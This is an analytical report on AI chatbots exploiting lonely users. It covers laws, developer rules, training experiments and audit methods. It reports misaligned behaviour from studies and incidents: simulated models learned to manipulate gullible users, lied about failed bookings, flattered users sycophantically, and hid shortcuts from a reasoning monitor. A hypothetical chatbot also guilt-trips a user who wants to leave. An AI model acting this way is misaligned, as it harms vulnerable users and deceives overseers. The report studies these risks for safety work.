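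Besides these bans, the draft requires providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to step in when they find extreme emotions or addiction. Providers must encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and must not offer them simulations of their relatives. The rule on simulations could protect a widow from paying to keep talking to an imitation of her husband, but it would also deny her that comfort if she wanted it.

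A duty to assess emotions requires companies to collect the same information that an exploiter would want. Because loneliness detectors make many mistakes, companies would also intervene with people who are not in trouble. The proposed EU rule on memory would instead limit the information providers can use to recognise a problem that develops over weeks.

### Developers' documents

Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that describes how its Claude models should think and behave. It relies mostly on Claude's judgement instead of fixed rules. Under the constitution, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. It also lists the safety of vulnerable groups among the values Claude should weigh, alongside people's welfare and autonomy.

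The constitution's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks Claude to write code may not want to learn programming, and it is fine for them to rely on Claude to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does or give it another name and personality, but they cannot have it use manipulation, such as false urgency, against users' interests.

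OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In October 2025 the company added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The Spec also rules out psychological manipulation, and models are not supposed to pursue sales for OpenAI as a goal of their own.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. THE Journal, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Human control does not by itself prevent exploitation, because a company's staff could fully control a model and direct it to pressure lonely customers.

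Unlike Article 5(1)(b), the rules on manipulation in Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents do not depend on the user's age or on proof of significant harm. A model that uses judgement can also respond to a combination of circumstances that legislators did not foresee. But nobody can fine a company just for breaking its own constitution, and it is harder to tell when a model has judged badly than when it has used a banned phrase.

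These documents also govern only the model, not the rest of the product. The company's designers decide what the subscription costs, when a sales banner appears and how many screens a customer must click through to cancel. A service could therefore exploit its customers even if its model follows the rules.

### A widower, a subscription and an investment

Suppose a 71-year-old widower tells a general-purpose assistant that it is the only one he talks to. Soon afterwards he gets an offer of longer conversations for $20 a month, and accepts. When he later tries to cancel, the assistant replies that it will be lonely without him. He then asks whether he should put $50,000 into an investment recommended by an online friend. The assistant does not have to infer his loneliness, because he has disclosed it.

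Article 5(1)(b) probably does not prohibit the upgrade offer. His vulnerability may come from bereavement rather than age, and $240 a year is unlikely to count as significant harm unless he is poor or the service also damages his health. The timing could count as manipulation under Article 5(1)(a), especially if the company deliberately sends offers after such confessions, but the harm may still be too small.

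Washington's rule for minors would suit this case better, but it doesn't apply to him. The rule would ban the message "upgrade so that we can stay together" without requiring proof of harm, but would allow a plain notice of the price. Anthropic's constitution would also rule out emotional pressure in the assistant's replies, but it would not cover a banner that the company's software displayed beside the conversation.

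In the cancellation case, New York's restriction on simulated emotions applies directly to the assistant's claim that it will be lonely. The restriction protects users under 18, but Brinsa notes that companies must give every user the child's version until they have established that the user is an adult. The widower might therefore be protected until then. The Chinese draft would require an easy exit whatever his age.

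A plea that costs him one more monthly payment would probably be lawful under Article 5. Under the developers' stricter rules, a model should help him cancel without making him feel guilty. But if the cancel button is hidden three menus deep, even a helpful model can only tell him where to find it.

Bans on exploitation restrict the assistant's own conduct but don't require it to protect the widower from someone else. If it responds to the investment with bland advice about diversification and he loses his savings, it has probably broken none of the rules above. The friend may well breach Article 5 if he uses an AI system to deceive the widower, since the Commission lists scams aimed at older people as an example. But fraud is already a crime, so another prohibition is unlikely to deter the friend.

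A duty to use judgement is the most useful here. The assistant could ask how he met the friend and whether they have met in person, explain how romance-baiting scams work, and suggest that he speak to his bank before sending anything. Memory would also help if he had mentioned three weeks ago that the friendship began with a message to the wrong number, which is a warning sign. Extending New York's memory restriction to lonely adults might prevent the assistant from using that detail, while the EU proposal's safety exception would allow its use only if safety includes avoiding fraud.

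### Special protection and paternalism

One objection to protecting lonely people is that it treats them as less competent than other adults. The widower has run his own life for decades, and $20 a month may be a good price for conversations he enjoys. Loneliness is not a cognitive impairment, and experiments have found that companion chatbots can relieve it temporarily. If the law added lonely people to the groups in Article 5(1)(b), companies might refuse to sell them services that other adults can buy. Companies would also have to decide who is lonely, and would often be wrong. The IAPP column describes the American bills as attempts to "regulate loneliness" by deciding what a healthy synthetic relationship looks like.

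A duty owed to every customer avoids much of this. A company can stop its chatbot from pleading with customers who want to leave, stop timing offers to moments of distress, and make cancelling as easy as subscribing. It can do all this without identifying lonely users, and the widower remains free to buy the upgrade. Shops must likewise use accurate scales for every customer, and customers don't find this patronising.

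Universal rules are not enough, because some conduct is harmless to most people but harmful to a few. A message each morning asking how someone slept, for example, may please a busy user but encourage dependence in an isolated one. Allowing such messages for everyone would leave some users worse off, but a ban would deprive many people, including many lonely people, of something they like. Letting users choose whether to receive them is a reasonable compromise, though the people most at risk of dependence may be the most likely to opt in.

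Extra care for a particular user is easiest to defend when it adds information and leaves the decision to that user. Warning the widower about his friend's investment does this, but blocking the payment or calling his son without permission does not. Anthropic's constitution similarly says that when someone chooses a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their autonomy. But fraud is a harder case than a dangerous hobby, because the widower's choice is based on someone else's lies. Respecting his autonomy therefore includes trying hard to show him that he may be the victim of a scam, even if he finds the questions intrusive.

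## Training experiments on exploiting and protecting users

If training rewards users' approval, and some users approve of replies that harm them, a model can learn to exploit those users even if its developer has written a rule against it. In simulations, models learned to treat a small group of gullible users badly and everyone else well. The remedies researchers have tried have only partly worked, and some made the harm harder to see.

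### How approval becomes exploitation

Companies adjust their language models using ratings of replies. Many of the ratings come from paid reviewers, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user costs nothing and shows what customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer trains on these ratings again and again. Each round has three steps:

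1. The current model talks to many users.
2. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mark the conversations that users liked most and least.
3. Training makes replies like the popular ones more likely and replies like the unpopular ones less likely. The adjusted model then starts the next round.

A model gives different replies to the same message, and this variation is enough for training on user approval to start changing its behavior. Suppose a man who has been sober for a month says he wants a drink. Most replies discourage him, but a few call one glass understandable, and he gives one of those a thumbs-up. The next version of the model is a little more indulgent on average, so its most indulgent replies go further than before. If he approves of those too, the model may be recommending a drink after a few more rounds. This can happen without any engineer choosing it and without the model having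 a goal of harming him.

The effect of training also depends on what the company counts as approval. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment on goodbyes, clinging replies kept people talking partly by making them angry. Training on ratings could discourage such replies, because an angry user might well give a thumbs-down. Training on the number of messages would encourage them, because angry messages count as much as happy ones.

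### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that rarely behaved badly at first because of its safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and other language models played the users and predicted the users' ratings.

| Setting | What simulated users reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
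| Help with bookings | News that the booking worked | To lie about failed bookings or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | Advice that led to an enjoyable experience | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In these first experiments all the users were gameable, meaning they rewarded harmful replies with positive feedback. This assumption is fair for bookings, because no user could see the booking system's error message. It is much less realistic for therapy-style talk, where many people would rate an unwelcome but truthful reply higher than one encouraging them to steal.

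### Targeting 2% of users

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user. The backgrounds of "gameable" users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot therapist, while the other users' backgrounds implied that they were independent and made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The result did not depend on the exact wording of the backgrounds, and it held when they did not call the gameable users gullible.

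A small hypothetical example shows why training leads to this. Suppose harmful encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 90% of gameable users and 10% of others, while honest advice gets one from 20% of gameable users and 80% of others.

| Model's behaviour | Approval from gameable users (2%) | Approval from others (98%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 20% | 80% | 78.8% |
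| Harmful with everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Harmful only with gameable users | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

Targeting gullible users earns the highest average approval, but only 1.4 percentage points more than honesty, so a company that watches the average would barely notice it. Training, however, adjusts the model conversation by conversation. Each thumbs-up a gullible user gives a harmful reply makes such replies more likely for people who sound gullible. If the model can tell the groups apart, ratings from everyone else do little to counteract this.

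The model does have to tell them apart well. Let q be the chance that a user who gives a certain cue is gameable, G the approval a harmful reply gains with a gameable user, and L the approval it loses with anyone else. A harmful reply raises expected approval only if

qG > (1 − q)L, or q > L / (G + L)

In the example, G and L are both 70 points, so encouraging harmful wishes in flagged users would raise approval only if q exceeded 50%. Out of 1,000 users, a cue with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag 16 of the 20 who are gameable and 196 of the 980 who are not. That would make q 7.5%, so encouraging harmful wishes in everyone flagged would lower approval.

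In the experiment, the cue was close to perfect because the description in a user's background also determined how that user gave feedback. Real signs of vulnerability are weaker, but they may be strong enough for milder harms. If a flattering or slightly clingy reply lost only 5 points with other users, the threshold would fall to 6.7% and the weak cue would just exceed it. Training on approval is therefore more likely to produce mild exploitation of people who merely seem vulnerable, and serious exploitation only where the signs are clear.

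Loneliness would become such a cue only if lonely users rated harmful replies differently from other users. If both groups rate flattery the same way, training will produce the same amount of flattery for both. Williams and colleagues simulated gullibility and dependence on a therapist, not loneliness. Earlier experiments found small or inconsistent links between loneliness and trust, which give no strong reason to equate loneliness with the simulated traits. A user who says that a chatbot is the only one they talk to is closer to the simulated users than a lonely person who has never used a chatbot for support.

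### Safety data and filters

A developer could try to prevent this by mixing ordinary safety training into each round. Williams and colleagues tested this with two public datasets of human judgements about harmless and harmful replies. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they did make some models look safer on general tests. This is probably because a model can satisfy both kinds of training at once, by behaving well on the sort of request that the safety datasets cover and badly with a gullible person seeking encouragement.

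Filtering was more effective. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and vetoed the harmful ones, so a thumbs-up for encouraging drug use would no longer count. The researchers tried basing the veto on a simple question about harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm score with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they also trained the model against the vetoed replies. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the versions was clearly best.

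In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Like the lie, this avoids giving users an unwelcome error message, and a judge reading the conversation may see only a thoughtful question. It may be worse for users than the lie, which they would have discovered at the airport.

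The filter failed differently in the therapy and political settings. It recognised and removed most of the harmful replies there, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline ones that passed. With a fixed cut-off, training rewards the model for getting as close to the cut-off as possible, and random variation in its replies pushes some of them over. Filtering out the worst conversations doesn't remove the cause of the behaviour, which is that some users give better ratings to replies that are worse for them.

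Using paid reviewers to rate replies would remove some of the incentive for a model to exploit individual weaknesses. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the reviewer who will rate its reply, so it cannot adapt to that person. It can still learn tricks that work on reviewers in general.

### Simulated and real approval

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and conversations with gullible users ended after a single reply. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase. Dependence on a companion chatbot develops over months, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether training would produce it. The models were also small by current standards. Similar harm emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not specific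 to Llama. But results from 2024 models do not show how often today's much stronger models would learn to target users. Stronger models might pick up subtler cues about a user, but they might also retain more of their safety training.

Real people sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which participants preferred sycophantic models (ones that flatter users or agree with them too readily) even when the models gave bad advice. People who received sycophantic advice about a conflict also became less willing to apologise and more convinced they were right.

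*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude. Users tended to favourably rate conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversations could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. This would be a problem if a company trained on the ratings. However, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply.

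These findings make it realistic to assume that user feedback can be gamed, but they concern users in general. If most people like flattery, training on approval will produce a model that flatters everyone. The targeting that Williams and colleagues found requires some users to reward behavior that other users punish.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had become too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

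OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including accuracy, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's early assessment, this and other changes each looked useful alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases the chatbot's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse.

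Users' approval affected the model's release as well as its training. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 thread on the company's community forum).

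This is the closest real case to the simulations, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The company also described a general change in behaviour and gave no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users.

### Training against emotional reliance

In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was researching emotional reliance on its models but did not yet check for it before releasing them. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch, as other safety problems can. Five months later it added a rule against fostering emotional reliance to its Model Spec. OpenAI rewards replies for following the Model Spec, so the rule can influence training directly.

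How much influence it has depends on its weight against the other signals. Imagine two replies to a lonely user, each scored from 0 to 1 for approval and for avoiding unhealthy reliance. A clinging reply scores 0.9 for approval and 0.4 for avoiding reliance. A kind reply that also asks about the user's friends scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and avoiding reliance has weight 1 − w, the clinging reply wins when

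0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.9(1 − w), which means w > 0.625

A company could therefore keep its rule against encouraging reliance and still produce a model that encourages it, by giving more weight to user approval in training. The GPT-4o update seems to have gone wrong in a similar way, with a new training signal weakening an older safeguard.

Scoring reliance is also difficult because the same affectionate reply can comfort one user and make another dependent. A grader who sees only that reply cannot tell which will happen. If graders mark down all affection to be safe, the model's replies will become colder, even to lonely people who were in no danger of dependence. Graders could judge better if they saw a user's whole history, but the user would lose some privacy.

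### Warmth and accuracy

Training can also make a model worse for vulnerable people even when it doesn't use anyone's approval as a signal. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten to be warmer, while keeping the content the same as far as possible. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. The final results appeared in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

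The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, with an error rate 7.43 percentage points higher on average. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Warmth training also made the models more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. When a question contained both a mistaken belief and an emotion, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 points higher than the original models', compared with 6.8 points higher when it contained neither.

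Warmth itself seems to be the main cause of the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not generally damaged them. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Retraining on this material therefore does not by itself make models less accurate, although the cold replies may differ from the warm ones in more than warmth.

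A lonely person who sounds sad might therefore get worse answers from a warm chatbot than a cheerful person would. But the results don't extend to every way of sounding lonely. Expressions of closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference to the gap, and it shrank to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration or deference. The researchers did not test statements of loneliness, and a single sentence attached to a quiz question is a poor proxy for a long friendship with a companion app.

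The extra errors could help someone exploit the user, although an error such as telling a sad user that the Earth is flat is not exploitation in itself, because nobody profits from it. If a grieving widower says that he trusts his new online friend's investment, his message combines sadness with a mistaken belief, and a model that tends to agree in such cases may fail to warn him. Developers could avoid this without giving up warmth by training on many examples of replies that are kind and also correct the user, and then checking accuracy separately on messages from people in distress.

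### Penalties and hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer who found "this user is lonely, so he will pay" in that reasoning might train the model not to write such things. A result from Google suggests that such training could hide the problem without solving it.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose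 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. This evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, and it concerns shortcuts rather than manipulation.

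The same could happen with manipulation, because the incentives are similar. If training still rewards approval gained by clinging to lonely users but penalizes any reasoning that mentions loneliness, the model scores best by clinging to them and leaving loneliness out of its reasoning. Similarly, in the booking experiment, a filter against obvious lies left subtler steering in place.

Developers could sensibly penalise manipulative replies in training and use the model's reasoning only for monitoring. If a chatbot tells a departing user that it will be lonely without them, the reply itself is harmful, so training the model not to say it removes some harm even if nothing else changes. The reasoning harms nobody who doesn't read it, and it may be the best evidence of why the model replied as it did. Developers would still have to reduce the reward for manipulation, or the model may replace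 a banned sentence with a subtler one.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead when training has not penalised it. Williams and colleagues took a model trained partly on gullible users, without written reasoning, and asked it to write out its reasoning. It almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, so a monitor who looked only for openly selfish motives would have missed most of these cases.

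### Rewarding a user's later judgement

Because people often rate a reply before they know its consequences, a developer could wait and reward the judgement they reach afterwards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version of this with chatbots that advise shoppers. The difference between the two kinds of rating can be written as

rating now = E[U(s)], with s drawn from what the user believes

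rating later = E[U(s)], with s drawn from what actually happens, or from a simulation of it

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution the shopper needs, U(s) is how good that state is for the shopper, and E is the average over the possibilities. A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by changing what the shopper believes, for example by falsely promising 8K resolution, but this can't raise the later rating because the lie doesn't change the television. Waiting for real outcomes is slow and can hurt people, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the purchase and its result before another simulated shopper gave the rating. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the chatbot gains nothing by distorting its claims as long as they don't influence the simulation.

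The researchers then tested two finished models on 200 people, who shopped for items with hidden features. In the table below, the true benefit is −1 if the purchase fails the shopper's requirement, 0 if the shopper buys nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
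| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers were about equally happy with both chatbots before they learned the outcome, so immediate ratings alone would have given a company no reason to prefer the honest one. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, at least when the outcome is clear and arrives soon.

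Companionship is much harder to evaluate. A buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but a man who has talked to a chatbot every night for a year cannot know what friendships he would otherwise have made. Any simulation of those friendships would be a guess, and Liang and colleagues themselves caution that simple simulations may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Luck also adds noise, because an investor may thank a chatbot for reckless advice that happened to make money.

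The chatbot could also influence the later judgement. In the shopping experiment, it had no further contact with the customer before the second rating, but a companion chatbot keeps talking to its user. Over a year, it might persuade him that his old friends never understood him, and he would then sincerely approve of having lost them. *Who's in Charge?* found that users often expressed regret in real conversations that showed signs of a chatbot having distorted their values or actions, and that they rated those conversations lower. A reward based on regret would detect such cases but miss the people whom the chatbot had fully convinced.

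The people who answer a later survey may also be atypical. Suppose 60 of 100 lonely users still use a companion app after six months, and 80% of them are glad they started, compared with 30% of the 40 who left. A survey inside the app would show 80% approval, but only 60% of the original 100 are glad. Training on the survey would reward whatever pleases the users who stay, including anything that makes leaving hard. The company could survey former users as well, and avoid asking anyone right after they have talked to the chatbot. It could also ask about specific events, such as whether users spent more than they meant to or stopped seeing a friend, because a chatbot can more easily change how people feel about a loss than make them forget it.

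## Tests and audits for exploitation of lonely users

The main benchmarks and audits of 2025 and 2026 cover companionship, manipulation and emotional dependence, but none varies how lonely a user seems while holding everything else constant. Anyone with ordinary access to a chatbot could run such a test. It would detect pressure within a conversation, but not dependence that builds over months.

### What an average score hides

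A chatbot that gives harmful replies in 2% of conversations gets the same average score whether it harms all users at the same rate or harms only the loneliest 2%, in every conversation. The models in Williams and colleagues' experiment that learned to target 2% of simulated users would also have looked almost harmless on average.

A grader who knows nothing about the user can also miss harm. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model then graded each reply twice, once with a profile of the user and once without. For highly vulnerable users, the same replies fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the grader saw the profile. For the least vulnerable users, they scored 5 to 6. Including as many as five facts about the user in the question, so that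 the chatbot could adapt its advice, did not close the gap.

The profiles combined isolation with debt, illness and other problems, so the drop cannot be attributed to isolation. Kempermann and colleagues also did not check the grades against human judgements. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applies the same double grading to real conversations from four countries in the Global South.

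### Writing a matched pair

In a matched-pair test, evaluators give a system two conversations that differ only in signs of loneliness and compare the replies. For example, a user asks a companion app whether to renew his $20 subscription and then says goodnight. In one version he mentions having had nobody to talk to lately, and in the other he mentions having just had a long talk with a friend. His age, income, request and message length stay the same.

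Mood is harder to hold constant, because having nobody to talk to is sad. Sadness alone can change a chatbot's replies, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with models trained to be warm. A third version, in which the user has a good friend but has just failed his driving test, would help separate loneliness from sadness. A fourth, in which he lives alone and enjoys it, would show whether the system is reacting to isolation rather than loneliness.

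The tester runs each version many times because a model's replies vary. Every run starts with a fresh account or an empty memory. Graders then compare four kinds of pressure.

| Pressure on the user to | Difference that may be justified | Difference that suggests exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | A warmer goodbye | Guilt or a teasing hint when the user leaves |
| Spend | A reminder that he can cancel | More sales offers, or offers tied to the relationship |
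| Disclose | A question about how he is coping | Questions about his savings, or requests for secrets |
| Avoid other people | None, though the chatbot may suggest calling a friend | Remarks that his friends do not understand him |

A chatbot may reasonably reply differently to lonely users, so a difference alone does not prove exploitation. The difference is exploitative only if it serves the company or somebody else at the user's expense. One useful check is whether the company would be willing to tell the user why the replies differ. It could easily admit that the chatbot asked a user about his sister because he sounded lonely, but would find it much harder to admit that he got a sales offer for the same reason.

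Graders should not know which version produced a reply, since they may expect lonely users to get worse treatment. The tester can hide the user's messages and cut phrases that reveal the version, such as "I'm sorry you feel alone". But graders without context miss harm, as the experiment with user profiles shows. Two rounds of grading would deal with both problems. Blind graders would count specific acts, such as sales offers and pleas to stay, and other graders would then read whole conversations and judge whether those acts were reasonable for that user.

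### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose harmful replies rise from 2% of conversations with ordinary users (p₁) to 5% with lonely ones (p₂). For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of conversations needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates, 3.5%. This gives about 590 conversations per group. Smaller differences cost much more to detect. A rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 per group.

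Testing four kinds of pressure also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the four results were independent, at least one would reach the 5% level by chance 19% of the time. Dividing the significance level by four keeps this risk to at most 5%, but raises the required sample to about 840 conversations per group.

The conversations should come from many scripts. If a tester ran a single script 590 times, the result would apply only to that script. An average across scripts can also mislead. With 20 scripts, a rise in the average from 2% to 5% could mean that the rate rose slightly on every script, or that it rose from 2% to 62% on one and did not change on the rest. The second pattern would point to a specific fault that the developer could fix.

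Writing a lonely user's messages for a test takes far less work than searching for such users. If 2% of users belong to the targeted group, a random sample needs about 29,500 conversations to include 590 of theirs. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would have to scan about 36,900 conversations to find that many, but graders would need to read only the roughly 7,800 it flagged. However, the graders would see only users whose loneliness shows in their messages, and the company might treat the others differently.

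### Long conversations with simulated users

Because a scripted pair cannot react to what the chatbot does, researchers study longer conversations by having a language model play the user. Anyone who can pay for access to the models can do this.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 30 kinds of user in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or insecure attachment, and one of six aims, such as becoming dependent on the chatbot. Another Claude model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

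The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six aims, and these users got less concerning replies. This comparison is the closest any of these audits comes to a matched-pair test, but a depressed user who feels very alone differs from a healthy one in much more than loneliness.

Scores worsened as conversations went on, and worsened earlier and more sharply when users sought dependence. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one. The chatbot's later replies were then safer too, for at least five more exchanges. A test that sends one message and grades one reply would miss this escalation.

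These scores do not measure how often real users meet such behaviour, because the simulated users were trying to provoke it. The scores also depend on which model does the auditing. When GPT-5 replaced the original simulated user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, which was still better than any other model's score in the original audit. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that automated audit results, including those for sycophancy, can also change with the background material given to the auditing model.

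### Whether simulated lonely users behave like real ones

The 27 clinicians who rated exchanges for Weilnhammer and colleagues gave them an average realism score of 4.15 out of 5 and called only 1% clearly artificial. But a set of conversations can be unrepresentative even if each one is believable. If they all portrayed the same lonely man, an auditor would learn nothing about the other ways in which lonely people talk.

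In customer service, simulated users are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that they were wordier and more polite than real customers. Only 1.0% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer were short, compared with 15.3% of people's messages. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap in behavior.

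Simulation can also exaggerate harm. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones. It is therefore hard to say whether an audit with simulated lonely users would overstate or understate the problem.

A model told to play a lonely person may mention its loneliness in the first message and welcome any friendliness. Many real lonely people never mention their loneliness, and they tend to be warier of others. To check how closely the simulated users match real ones, researchers could recruit people with a wide range of loneliness scores and have them talk to the same chatbot. They could then compare how soon real and simulated users disclose loneliness, how long they stay and how they respond when the chatbot pleads with them not to leave.

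### Benchmarks of companionship and dependence

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours seen in people who bond with chatbots. It classifies replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. All four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4) reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

*EIBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that uses simulated users, reports that current models are good at support and building rapport but struggle to maintain boundaries when a user pushes against them. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to distinguish real support from performed warmth, in Chinese and English. Models designed for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom. A company that chooses the model users find most absorbing might therefore pick one of the worst at supporting them.

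A reply that reinforces companionship is not exploitation on its own. It may be what the user wants, and it harms nobody unless it leads to dependence or is used to sell something.

OpenAI tests how often a model avoids replies that break the company's policy on unhealthy emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a score of 0.507 for the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model and 0.976 for the October version. The improvement is large, but the company built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Some of those failures would have been due to chance, so even an unchanged model might score somewhat better on a second attempt.

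In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI added mental health tests with adversarial simulated users and its first dedicated tests for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for under-18s, including emotional reliance. OpenAI warns that these difficult cases do not show how often problems occur in normal use. The results also depend on OpenAI's own definition of unhealthy reliance and do not compare lonely users with others.

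Automated graders may miss the signs of dependence too. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) tested how well language models detect relational risks in AI companionship. The models detected between 33% and 78% of cases of emotional distress after a conflict, depending on the model and the instructions. All but one of the detection rates are multiples of one ninth, so there were probably only about nine cases. A company that used such a detector to show that dependence was rare might be missing much of it.

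### Reviews of real conversations

Real conversations avoid the problems of simulation, but outsiders can rarely get them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu et al., 2026) analysed about 47,000 messages from earlier research. Users of Replika and Character.AI had donated 553 transcripts, of which 145 were usable. Another 110 people had talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. The researchers sorted users' messages by the kind of distress expressed and estimated how likely each chatbot was to respond with advice, comfort, a question or something else.

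Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 became less likely to ask a follow-up question when users expressed inner distress, with the chance falling by about 8 percentage points a week. It set boundaries or referred users elsewhere more often, but seldom challenged what they said.

Chu and colleagues also compared users by psychological risk, which they measured with questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness. High-risk users who described outside troubles to GPT-4.1 were 27 points less likely than others to get a follow-up question. On Replika, high-risk users who expressed inner distress were 26 points more likely to get one. These comparisons are exploratory, and some of the groups were small. The researchers combined the three questionnaires, so the results cannot show what loneliness contributed.

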